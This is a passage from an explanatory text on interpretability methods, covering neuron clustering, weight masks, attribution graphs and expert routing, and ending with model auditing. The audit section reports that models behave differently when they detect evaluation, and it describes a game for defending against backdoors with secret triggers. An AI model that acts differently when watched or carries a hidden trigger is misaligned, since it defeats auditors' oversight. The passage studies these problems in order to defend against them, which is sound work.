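An observer can also ignore the connections and group neurons that behave alike, either in what activates them or in what they affect. For example, two neurons might both respond to a vertical stroke on the left of an image, but one raises the score for 4 and the other raises the score for 6. These neurons are alike only in the first sense.

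Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, compared eight measures of similarity, four of each kind. The *upstream* ones ask, for instance, whether two neurons' activities rise and fall together across inputs:

$$S_{ij} = \frac{1}{K-1}\left|\sum_{n=1}^{K} \big(h_i(x_n) - \bar h_i\big)\big(h_j(x_n) - \bar h_j\big)\right|.$$

Here $h_i(x_n)$ is the activity of neuron $i$ on input $x_n$, and $\bar h_i$ is its average over the $K$ inputs. The *downstream* measures show whether small changes in the two neurons' activities would have similar effects on the output, or whether the effect of changing one depends on the other. For each measure, Lange and colleagues looked for the grouping with the highest $Q$. This is the modularity score that Béna and Goodman used, but computed from similarities instead of connections.

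They did this for 249 networks trained on handwritten digits, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The upstream measures mostly agreed with one another about which neurons belonged together, as did the downstream measures, but there was little agreement between the two families. The neurons in a single layer of a trained network can therefore be grouped in at least two different ways, each of which could reasonably be called functional.

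These experiments also suggest why dropout makes networks look more modular. Dropout raised $Q$ more than any other method Lange and colleagues tried, although they had expected it to reduce modularity by spreading functions over many neurons. It hardly changed the number of clusters but increased the redundancy within each one. Neurons became near-copies of one another, perhaps so that one can replace another that drops out. Lange and colleagues remark that this redundancy has little to do with what people ordinarily mean by a module, and suggest that it may also explain why Filan and colleagues found stronger clusters in networks trained with dropout.

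Grouping neurons by similarity can also miss a working module, because the module's members need not resemble each other. A cat module could have one neuron for ears and another for whiskers, which respond to different things and have different effects until a later neuron combines them. The method also puts each neuron in only one group, so it can't represent a neuron that belongs to several modules, as some do in the networks of Saha and colleagues.

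### Switching off the weights a task doesn't need

Weights are more specific than neurons, because two computations can pass through the same neuron using different connections. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, therefore look for modules among the weights. The observer first names a subtask, such as addition in a network that can both add and multiply, and then finds the weights it needs:

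1. Freeze the trained weights and give each one a switch that keeps or removes it. Every switch starts with a 90% chance of keeping its weight.
2. Train the switches on examples of the subtask alone, with a penalty for keeping weights.
3. At the end, keep every weight whose switch favours keeping it. The result is a *mask*, and the weights it keeps are the proposed module.

The switches can only be on or off. If they could take values in between, training them could rescale the weights and perhaps build a new function instead of finding an existing one.

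Inverting the mask tests whether the module is needed, because it removes the module and leaves everything else. If the network then fails at addition but still multiplies correctly, the weights for addition were separate from those for multiplication.

In networks trained to add or multiply two-digit numbers, the two operations shared more weights near the input and output than in the middle, and multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition. When Csordás and colleagues applied the addition mask to an ordinary feedforward network and gave it multiplication problems, it tended to add, so the masks had found some specialisation.

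The second experiment tested whether networks reuse a module. A network received four numbers, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and had to return the last two digits of both $a + b$ and $c + d$. One adding module would be enough if it handled the pairs in turn, so Csordás and colleagues gave the feedforward network one pair at a time. It still learned a separate adder for each pair. Removing the weights needed for the first pair cut accuracy on that pair from 100% to 20%, but accuracy on the second pair was still 94%. In a recurrent network, the accuracies after removal were 2% and 100%.

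A reconstruction that assumes reuse can be wrong even if it explains the network's behaviour. Here, a single adder would be the shortest explanation, but the network does not work that way. Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is hard to learn because the same weights have to both move data around the network and transform it.

Masks and clusters can also give different impressions of a network. In image classifiers, Csordás and colleagues found weights that mattered almost exclusively for one label, whereas Hod and colleagues found no such specialisation in their clusters. The two results are compatible because masking starts from a chosen label. Its main limitation is that it can only locate subtasks somebody has already thought of. And with $N$ weights there are $2^N$ possible masks, so one of them may perform the subtask by combining weights that don't normally work together. Inverting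 the mask partly guards against this by testing what the network can do without those weights.

### Pruning until the structure shows

If a task has a known structure, one can check whether a trained network has the same structure. *Neural Sculpting* (Patil, Michael and Dovrolis, 2023) used functions of a few bits, built from simple logic gates. In one function, the first two outputs depended only on the first two inputs, and the last two outputs only on the last two inputs, so one would expect a network to compute the two pairs of outputs separately.

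To see whether trained networks did so, Patil and colleagues multiplied the absolute weights along every path from an input to an output and added up the products. Networks with one hidden layer had clearly weaker paths between unrelated inputs and outputs. Networks with two or three hidden layers did not, even though they computed the function perfectly.

An output may not depend on an input even when the weights form strong paths between them, because the paths' effects can cancel. For instance, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is always zero, but the two paths from $x$ have a combined strength of 2.

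A second function had a part that several outputs reused, and three neurons in one layer followed by two in the next were enough to compute it. Wide networks also learned the function, but they spread the computation over nearly all their neurons.

Patil and colleagues then pruned the networks in two stages. First, they repeatedly cut the neurons whose removal would do the least harm, retraining the network after each cut. When it could no longer match its original accuracy, they went back to the last version that could and tried removing fewer neurons at a time. They then removed individual connections in the same way, starting with the weakest. Pruning in this order revealed both kinds of structure. Removing connections first left too many neurons in place, which hid the reused part.

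To find modules in the pruned network, Patil and colleagues grouped the neurons in each layer that led to the same later neurons, then merged strongly connected groups across layers. They report that the method recovered the structure of a wide range of logical functions and of two tasks based on images of digits.

Pruning a network in rounds, with more training after each, may not recover the original network's modules, because the result is a new network that performs the same task. If the original had two adders and the pruned version has one, the method has found a good way to organise the task, but not the way the original network did it. The method is therefore more useful for getting a modular network than for explaining an existing one.

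### Splitting the weights instead of the neurons

More recent methods write the network's weights as a sum of components instead of sorting neurons or whole weights into groups, so several components can share a single weight. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first of these methods, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition. According to the summary in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), the method trains the components so that they add up to the original weights and only a few simple ones are needed for any given input. For each batch of examples, it estimates how much each component contributes to the outputs and keeps only the largest contributors.

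A layer with two inputs and two outputs is enough to show what this involves. Its weights split into two components in many ways, including these:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

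In the first split, each component handles one input. In the second, one component handles what the two inputs have in common and the other handles their difference. Nothing in the weights gives a reason to prefer one split over the other.

Which split needs fewer components per example depends on the data. If only one input is nonzero at a time, the first split needs one component per example and the second needs both. If the two inputs are always equal or opposite, such as $(3, 3)$ or $(3, -3)$, the second split needs one and the first needs both. If the inputs are two unrelated numbers, each split needs both components on almost every example, so this criterion doesn't favour either.

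The choice of components therefore depends on the examples as well as the weights. This is reasonable if a module is meant to be a part with a particular function, but two observers who study the same network on different data can find different components and both be correct.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* tested the method on three toy models, including one that spreads a single computation over several layers. Clustering neurons one layer at a time would miss such a computation. The paper lists the amount of computation the method needs and its sensitivity to settings among the things to improve.

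Two later methods change how the components are found. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition uses rank-one matrices, each of which maps one direction of a layer's input to one direction of its output. It also learns to predict which matrices matter for a given input, instead of always keeping a fixed number. Local Loss Landscape Decomposition, by Chrisman and colleagues, reconstructs gradients instead of weights. For each example, it takes the gradient of a measure of how far the output moves when the weights change. It then looks for a small set of directions in weight space, a few of which are enough to rebuild each gradient.

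*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* extends the stochastic version of parameter decomposition to transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Of the methods in this section, parameter decomposition comes closest to recovering an input-dependent graph, because it indicates which components each input uses. Researchers still have to interpret the components one by one, and may have to recombine the simplest ones to form a module.

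### Two explanations of one network

Many possible networks are consistent with the same behaviour. Reading the weights shows exactly which network it is, but that network may still have more than one correct explanation.

Consider a network that watches four lights, of which at most one is on, and returns 1 if any light is on. It has four hidden neurons:

- P responds to lights 1 and 2
- Q responds to lights 3 and 4
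- R responds to lights 1 and 3
- S responds to lights 2 and 4

Each neuron outputs 1 when it is active and 0 otherwise. If $s$ is the sum of these outputs, the network outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(s) - \mathrm{ReLU}(s-1)$, which is 1 whenever at least one neuron is active.

One observer removes R and S, finds that the network still works, and concludes that it checks the first two lights and the last two lights. Another observer removes P and Q instead, finds that the network still works, and concludes that it checks the odd lights and the even lights. Both have found a subnetwork that gives the right answer on every input. No single neuron or other pair would be enough, so there are exactly two smallest explanations, and they share no hidden neurons.

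More careful experiments would only partly settle the matter. Silencing P and R together makes the network miss light 1, which neither observer's account predicts. An experimenter who silenced every pair would learn that each light has two detectors and that the intact network uses all four neurons. Causal tests can therefore show that both short explanations are incomplete, but they can't show which one better explains how few neurons would be enough, because the two are equally good on that question.

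Preferring the smallest explanation doesn't help either, since both have two neurons. The number of ties can also grow quickly, and ten copies of this network side by side would have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ smallest working subnetworks. Real networks contain redundancy too, especially if dropout has produced near-copies, so an observer who finds one small working subnetwork shouldn't assume it is the only one.

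The name for a neuron's function is ambiguous in a different way. Suppose a neuron returns 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. If 1 stands for "present", the neuron computes AND. If 1 stands for "absent", it reports "absent" only when both things are absent, and so "present" when either is present, which makes it OR. No experiment can distinguish these descriptions, because they predict the same values in every case. This ambiguity is fairly harmless as long as observers state what 1 stands for.

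### The cost of finding the smallest explanation

The four-light example was easy because it had only 16 groups of hidden neurons to test. With 60 neurons there are $2^{60}$ groups, as many as the secret strings in the earlier 60-bit example, so testing them all is just as impractical.

A cleverer search can help, but probably not in every case. In a larger version of the network, with any number of lights and any assignment of lights to neurons, a group of neurons reproduces the network's behaviour if and only if every light has a detector in the group. Finding the smallest such group is the same as *set cover*, the problem of finding the fewest sets that together contain every item on a list. Set cover is NP-hard, so finding the smallest working subnetwork is also NP-hard, even for a network with one hidden layer and readable weights.

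The best clustering is also hard to compute. Finding the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, and Lange and colleagues note that finding the grouping with the highest $Q$ is NP-complete, so researchers use approximations and start them from many random points. Filan and colleagues found clustering less stable on the large photograph classifiers, so they used 100 starting points for those instead of ten.

These are worst-case results, and ordinary networks may be easier. Approximate answers can also be good enough. In the lights example, an observer can keep adding the neuron that detects the most lights not yet covered. With 1,000 lights, this uses at most about 7.5 times as many neurons as necessary. The observer can quickly confirm that the group works by trying each light in turn, but they generally can't rule out that a smaller group, or an entirely different one of the same size, would also work.

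## Tracing connections that change from input to input in large models

Clustering gives one map of a network for all inputs. For a large language model, that map would leave out much of what matters, because the model uses different connections for different texts. These models are transformers, which split text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and keep a list of numbers for each token's position, called the *residual stream*. Each layer reads these lists and adds its output to them.

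Attention is the main source of input-dependent connections. For each position, an *attention head* scores that position and every earlier one, turns the scores into attention weights with the softmax formula, and copies in a weighted mix of the information at those positions. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become attention weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. In another sentence the scores might be 0, 1 and 2, which would reverse the order of the attention weights even though the network's trained weights are the same.

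Softmax never returns exactly zero, so a head connects every position to all the later ones. To get a readable graph, an observer has to choose a cutoff, and a different cutoff gives a different graph.

Some transformers also have expert layers, which send each token to a few subnetworks called experts. The open-weight model gpt-oss-20b uses 4 of 32 experts per token in each of these layers, so each layer has 35,960 possible combinations. Activation functions also affect which connections are active, because when a ReLU neuron outputs zero, its outgoing connections have no effect on that input.

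### Building a graph for one prompt

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method for tracing the connections a language model uses on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. The method produces an *attribution graph*, whose nodes are mostly *features*. A feature is an artificial unit that is active on few inputs and often matches a recognisable concept, such as Texas. The researchers use features instead of neurons because a single neuron typically responds to several unrelated things.

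The procedure has six steps:

1. Train a replacement for the model's neurons. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer and every later one. Training pushes the features to reproduce what the neurons contributed, with as few features active as possible.
2. Adjust the replacement so that it matches the original model exactly on the chosen prompt.
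3. Compute how strongly each active feature affects each later one.
4. Remove the nodes that have little influence on the output.
5. Group features with similar roles and label the groups, by hand.
6. Change some of the features inside the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

The replacement model needs adjusting for each prompt because it is imperfect. Ameisen and colleagues trained 10 million features for an 18-layer research model, and the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard, in that the original's top prediction was correct but had a probability below 80%. To study one prompt, they add back whatever the features missed as *error nodes*. They also copy the attention weights and some scaling factors from the original model and hold them fixed.

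With these quantities fixed, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. If feature $s$ has activity $a_s$, its contribution to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the routes from $s$ to $t$ that don't pass through another feature, including routes through attention heads. Suppose a Texas feature has activity 2 and a weight of 0.6 to a "say Austin" feature, a "capital" feature has activity 3 and a weight of 0.3, and an error node contributes −0.4. The "say Austin" feature then receives $1.2 + 0.9 - 0.4 = 1.7$, and it switches on if that is above its threshold. On another prompt the attention weights would differ, so the 0.6 and the 0.3 could differ too.

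Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute size of every edge and rescale each node's inputs to sum to one. If $A$ now stands for the table of rescaled edges, then

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

gives the influence of each node on every other, added up over paths of all lengths. The influence along one path is the product of its edges, like the effective weight in Ghazi and colleagues' sketches, except that here the importance weights come from the replacement model instead of the developer.

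The default setting cuts the number of nodes by about a factor of ten. Ameisen and colleagues measure what remains with a *completeness score*, which is the share of the nodes' inputs that the graph accounts for, counting important nodes more heavily. For one prompt about an acronym, pruning had this effect:

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default) | 0.70 |
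| 27 | 0.58 |

### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might first identify Texas as the state. The answer is the same either way, so behaviour on this prompt can't show which process the model uses.

Lindsey and colleagues found a path from Dallas features to Texas features, which combined with features about capitals to support "Austin". They also found direct connections from Dallas to Austin, which worked alongside this two-step route.

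The researchers then tested the graph on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the "say a capital" features. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model represents the state in an intermediate step.

The researchers chose their labels and groups before running these tests, which makes it harder to adjust the explanation to fit the results. But some agreement between the tests and the graph is automatic, because each intervention holds the altered features fixed up to a chosen layer, and before that layer the direct effects have to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's final answer as the most important evidence. Ameisen and colleagues say they typically tried several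 layers and used the one with the largest effect.

Other groups can now run the same procedure. In *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Anthropic released a library that produces attribution graphs for popular open-weight models. Researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, have published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features.

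### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This estimate is subjective and concerns a 2024 model, so it may not apply to later models or methods. The published examples are the successes, and even those cover only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Many traces end at an error node, which has no inputs of its own in the graph. In one test, a user wrote a request for malware with scrambled letters and odd capitals, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the refusal.

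Small losses at each step compound along a path. One example graph, before pruning, had a completeness score of 0.80, but only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced all the way back to the prompt. If every step loses 20%, 64% remains after two steps.

The graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default when someone asks a question, and features for well-known people switch them off. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, an observer has to know that the "can't answer" features would otherwise have been active. The researchers found them by comparing that prompt with one about a made-up person, Michael Batkin.

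A more basic problem is that the graph describes the replacement rather than the original model, and a replacement could reproduce every layer's output on the training data while computing it differently. For example, Ameisen and colleagues traced a prompt about Copenhagen with a version of the method whose features write to only one layer. Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then reinforced each other over several layers. The usual method collapses such a chain into a single step. If the original model contains the chain, the usual graph has the wrong connections.

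To measure this problem, they made the same changes to the replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would be identical), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. In a separate test, the influence of one feature on another in the graph predicted the effect of removing the first from the original model, with a rank correlation of 0.72. The graphs are therefore a good source of hypotheses about individual connections, but long chains of them need testing.

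### Explaining the attention weights

Holding attention fixed makes the calculation manageable, but the graph then omits what determines where the model attends. For example, one prompt mentions visits to an Aunt Sally and breaks off in its second sentence, just after the word "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly continues with "Sally". The attribution graph shows a strong connection from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but not why the model attended to that word rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which this omission made their graphs essentially useless. They also kept attention fixed during their interventions, so those tests couldn't detect effects that work by changing it.

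Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill in much of this gap. An attention score depends on the residual stream at two positions: the *query* position, which receives the information, and the *key* position, which supplies it. Kamath and colleagues rewrite both as sums of features, using *sparse autoencoders*, networks trained to describe a layer's activity with a few active features. If the query features $f_i$ have activities $a_i$ and the key features $f_j$ have activities $b_j$, the score is

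$$\sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\, \big(f_i^\top W_{QK} f_j\big),$$

plus terms for constants and for whatever the features miss. The matrix $W_{QK}$ belongs to the head. Each pair of features contributes one term, so an observer can list the pairs that raised or lowered the score.

Suppose one pair contributes 3 to an attention score of 2, and the other two scores are 1 and 0. If those two stay the same, removing the pair lowers the first score to −1 and that position's attention weight from 0.67 to 0.09.

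In the Aunt Sally prompt, the relevant heads responded to a match between features for the name of an aunt or uncle at both positions. They also generally attended to names. To test this, Kamath and colleagues removed the key-side feature on "Sally" from the score calculation in roughly 3–10% of the heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted other typical names for aunts. When the researchers froze attention in the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect, probably because later heads otherwise compensate.

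They also studied a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The earlier graph showed only that the answer "B" came from the letter B in the list of options. With the new analysis, they found "correct answer" features on the tokens of the right option, and attention heads that attended more to tokens with those features.

Explaining the scores still doesn't fully explain the attention weights, because each weight also depends on the other positions' scores. If the scores change from 2, 1 and 0 to 2, 0 and −1, the first position's attention weight rises from 0.67 to 0.84 although its own score is the same. Explaining a weight therefore also requires examining the pairs behind the other positions' scores, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to pick out the important ones. They also had to give up the simple sums of the earlier graphs, because their nodes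 are features of the residual stream and effects that pass through the neuron layers are no longer linear.

Other researchers look for the few directions in the residual stream that a head uses. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) identify low-dimensional signals that one part of a model writes at a token and an attention head later reads. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) presents a way to split each attention score into contributions from known kinds of feature and a remainder that shows how much is unexplained.

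### From single graphs to a general description

A collection of traced graphs still does not give the routing rule. Anyone with a transformer's weights already has that rule in one sense, because running the model on a new text produces all its attention weights. But they lack a shorter description that would let them predict the connections without running the model.

One way to look for such a description is to join the graphs from many prompts. Ameisen and colleagues start with the part of each connection that is the same on every prompt. A feature $s$ writes to the residual stream in fixed directions, and a later feature $t$ reads from it in a fixed direction. The *virtual weight* between them,

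$$V_{st} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{s,\ell},\; W_{\text{enc}}^{t} \Big\rangle,$$

measures how well these directions match. The sum runs over the layers between the two features, $W_{\text{dec}}$ holds the directions in which $s$ writes, and $W_{\text{enc}}^{t}$ is the direction that $t$ reads. The calculation excludes anything that passes through attention.

Most of the resulting connections were hard to interpret. Millions of features share one residual stream, so two features that are never active together can have a large virtual weight by accident. Ameisen and colleagues call this *interference*. To reduce it, they multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how active $s$ is when $t$ is active:

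$$V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\, a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{st}.$$

The letters stand for "target-weighted expected residual attribution", and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over a large set of texts. Suppose $t$ has activity 1 on two texts out of four, and $s$ has activity 3 on one of those two and 0 on the others. The fraction is $0.75/0.5 = 1.5$, so a virtual weight of 0.4 becomes 0.6. If a feature is never active together with $t$, its virtual weight becomes zero, even if it was 2.

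This made many more connections interpretable, but the measure has a serious flaw: it can miss inhibitory connections. If $s$ switches $t$ off whenever $s$ is active, the two are never active together, so the measure also gives their connection zero. The link between known people and the "can't answer" features could disappear this way. The measure can also make a tiny virtual weight look important just because two features often occur together.

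The attempt worked best on arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept the features that were active on at least ten of them. Most connections among these features made sense. For $36 + 59$, one path combined the final digits 6 and 9 into a feature for sums that end in 5, while another estimated the total at around 92. Together the two paths gave 95. Features for $7 + 8$ also fed the features for sums that end in 5, so the description holds for many problems.

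Addition is an unusually favourable case, because the researchers could check every feature on every problem. They still mislabelled some features when they worked from ordinary text, and took a feature for $6 + 9$ to be one for any sum that ends in 5.

In ordinary language it is harder to tell which nodes in different graphs are the same. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" but found no feature that was active on all twelve. Each feature covered only some of the contexts in which the model outputs "during", and larger replacements divided those contexts more finely. To join the twelve graphs, someone would have to decide which features to treat as the same.

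Attention adds a further difficulty. Apart from effects of position and scaling, the number $f_i^\top W_{QK} f_j$ is the same on every input, so one could in principle tabulate it for every pair of features. But a million features would give a trillion pairs for each head, many of which would never occur together in real text.

### Do experts have recognisable jobs?

Expert layers look like an easier case. Like the softmax gates discussed earlier, the gate usually scores each expert with a weighted sum, here of the token's residual stream, and the layer uses the highest-scoring experts. An observer with the weights can read this rule directly, so they don't need the theory of whether behaviour identifies a mixture of experts, but they still have to find out what the gate responds to.

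Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) propose in *RouterInterp* that an expert specialises in many narrow and largely unrelated things, rather than in one topic such as medicine or computer code. They note that earlier attempts to find such topics mostly failed. The developers of the model Mixtral, for example, saw no obvious pattern in how topics were assigned to experts.

They tested this on gpt-oss-20b and on OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model that picks 8 of 64 experts. For each expert in one late layer, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the gate would choose it. They then sorted the features into about 50 clusters by meaning. If each expert had one topic, its 20 features would fall into a single cluster, while 20 random features would span about 16.6 clusters. On average, an expert's features spanned 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. One expert responded both to C and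 C++ preprocessor directives and to herbs and spices.

Such mixtures might arise because topics that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering with each other. They might also arise because training usually penalizes using experts unevenly, so if a batch covers only a few topics, the gate has to spread each topic over many experts. This second reason seems weaker for OLMoE, whose batches contain 4 million tokens and presumably cover many topics.

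Some experts do seem to specialise in particular tasks. Lasy and colleagues describe studies in which removing half of a model's experts left most of its coding ability intact, or switching off a few experts turned its refusals on and off. They reply that an expert can take part in a task without that task being its only function. This seems right, but their own test groups inputs by meaning, and an expert might apply the same operation to inputs that have nothing else in common. An expert with one clear function could then appear to handle a mix of unrelated topics.

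A classifier that used the features themselves predicted the gate's choices with an F1 score of 0.73 on gpt-oss-20b. F1 combines precision (the share of predictions that are right) with recall (the share of actual cases that the classifier finds), and a perfect score is 1.

Descriptions in words did less well. RouterInterp shows a language model examples where a feature is active and the gate chose the expert, together with examples where the feature is active and the gate didn't. The language model writes a description of the expert, and a second language model uses it to judge new passages. The gate had chosen the expert somewhere in 15% of these passages. The table compares average F1 scores:

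| How the prediction is made | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict that the gate chose the expert | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Look up the expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Describe the text on which the expert has most impact | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |

RouterInterp did better than both earlier methods in every layer tested, but its descriptions are still far from the actual rule. In one version on gpt-oss-20b, more than half of the passages it flagged were false alarms (precision 0.47), and it missed about a third of the real cases (recall 0.64). The quality of the features seems to matter, since predictions were worse in layers where the sparse autoencoder reproduced the model's activity less accurately.

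### Designs that are easier to read

An alternative is to train networks with simpler connections. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI trained *weight-sparse transformers*, in which most weights must be zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. They then pruned each network to the part it needed for a simple task. The remaining parts often had neurons that matched natural concepts, with few connections between them.

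At a given size, sparser weights made the networks easier to understand but worse at predicting text. Larger networks improved this trade-off, but the researchers had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, whereas gpt-oss-20b has about 20 billion weights. Sparse weights limit which connections a network can ever use, but attention still determines how strongly it uses them on each input, so the graph can still change from input to input.

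Expert models have a similar trade-off. Lasy and colleagues cite research in which the gate's choices became easier to interpret when a model had very many experts, but this took more experts than the number that makes the best use of computing power.

One can also make the network produce its communication graph explicitly. Weiss, Rahaman and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Attentive Circuits*, describe a network with two parts, one that generates a layout of modules and one that runs it. For questions about images, the sentence determines the layout and the image passes through it, much as in a neural module network but without a parser or hand-written rules. Each module $i$ has a *signature*, a vector $s_i$, and the probability that modules $i$ and $j$ can communicate is

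$$P_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1 - \cos(s_i, s_j)}{\epsilon}\right).$$

If $\epsilon$ is 0.5, two modules with identical signatures can always communicate, while two with perpendicular signatures can do so about 14% of the time.

Sentences that called for similar reasoning produced similar layouts. But when the layout was the same for every input and unconstrained in shape, training made all the signatures identical, which connected every module to every other. Weiss and colleagues had to add a penalty to keep the graph sparse. Even a network designed to have sparse connections may therefore need training that explicitly encourages them.

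Rossigneux and Haroun, whose networks keep only the most responsive group of neurons in a layer, encourage specialisation instead. They turn the strengths of the groups' responses into probabilities $q(x)$ and add this penalty to the training objective:

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} H\big(q(x_i)\big) - H(\bar q).$$

$B$ is the number of images in a batch, $\bar q$ is the average of their group probabilities, and $H$ is entropy, which is zero when one group has all the probability and largest when the probability is split evenly. With two images and two groups, the penalty is $0 - 0.69 = -0.69$ if the images are assigned to different groups with certainty. It is $0 - 0 = 0$ if both are assigned to the same group with certainty, and $0.69 - 0.69 = 0$ if the probability is split evenly for both. The penalty therefore favours clear choices that differ between images, and it doesn't use the images'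 labels.

A small image classifier with four groups in one layer reached 57.8% accuracy on 100 kinds of object, compared with 58.8% for an ordinary network. Which group won carried much more information about the label, at 0.65 nats against 0.04 (the maximum for four groups is 1.39). Related labels, such as different breeds of dog, shared a group about three times as often as expected by chance. With 16 groups, the method beat a separately trained gate by 56.8% to 51.0%.

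Silencing the groups gave more mixed results. Removing a group lowered accuracy by 22.4 percentage points on the labels that mainly used it and by 11.4 points on the others, a gap of 11.0. When Rossigneux and Haroun did the same to an ordinary network, accuracy fell more overall, but the gap was similar, at 10.6. The difference between the networks was clearer one layer later, where the gap was 18.2 points, against 6.8 in the ordinary network. The experiments used small vision networks and divided at most three layers, so they don't show whether the method could produce readable chains of modules through a whole language model.

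## What an audit can conclude from each kind of access

An auditor checks a developer's claims about a model, usually with whatever evidence the developer agrees to provide. Suppose the developer of a medical chatbot claims that a checking module examines every dose before the chatbot recommends it. This claim is about a connection between modules and covers every input, including those nobody has tried.

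Outputs on test inputs can show that the chatbot is unsafe, since one dangerous dose is enough, but not whether the checking module missed the mistake or never ran. A thousand correct doses wouldn't show that the module ran either, because the rest of the network might have got them right without any check. Outputs therefore support claims about how often the chatbot goes wrong, but not about which modules it used.

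### How many tests a rare route needs

Even a claim about how often something happens can take a lot of tests. If a module acts on a share $p$ of inputs, the probability that $n$ random tests all miss it is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

When $p$ is one in a million, an auditor needs about 3 million tests for a 95% chance of seeing the module act at least once. With 10,000 tests, the chance is about 1%. A service that answers 100 million questions a day would use the module about 100 times a day.

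If the network has 100 modules this rare, 3 million tests will miss about five of them on average, and the auditor needs about 7.6 million tests for a 95% chance of seeing them all. The auditor also has to notice that something odd has happened. If reviewers recognise only one in ten of a rare module's effects, the auditor needs 30 million tests instead of 3 million.

All of this assumes that the test inputs are independent draws from the same distribution as the inputs in use. A module that acts only on questions in Welsh will never act on an English test set. Three million questions made by putting different names into 300 templates may be worth little more than 300. (Theorem 5 also needs the module to act often enough, on the inputs that produced the sketches.)

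The calculation fails if the model can distinguish tests from real use and its routing depends on the difference. The chance of missing the module then depends on the share of *test* inputs on which it acts. If that share is zero, the chance is 100% for every $n$. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier work with OpenAI showing that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. Testing on recorded questions from real users would help, if the auditor can get them and the model can't detect the replay.

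### Judging each input as it arrives

An auditor who chooses the inputs can do much better than random sampling by guessing what activates a module. If a module acts only on questions about one drug, asking about each of 20,000 drugs will find it, however rarely patients mention that drug. But cryptographic results show that testing cannot feasibly find some behaviour triggered by particular inputs.

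The alternative is to stop looking for the trigger and examine each input when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game between an attacker and a defender. A *backdoor* is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on inputs with a secret trigger. The game goes like this:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$, which returns 0 or 1.
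2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a modified function $f^*$ from the same class of functions. It must differ from $f$ on the trigger, but on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with an ordinary random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each half the time, and has to say which.

The defender can read the complete description of the function and run it on random inputs, but has no second copy to compare it with. The defender has a chance because the trigger is random. If the attacker knew the trigger before choosing $f$, they could start with a function that already had an oddity at the trigger and remove it, and the two cases could look exactly alike.

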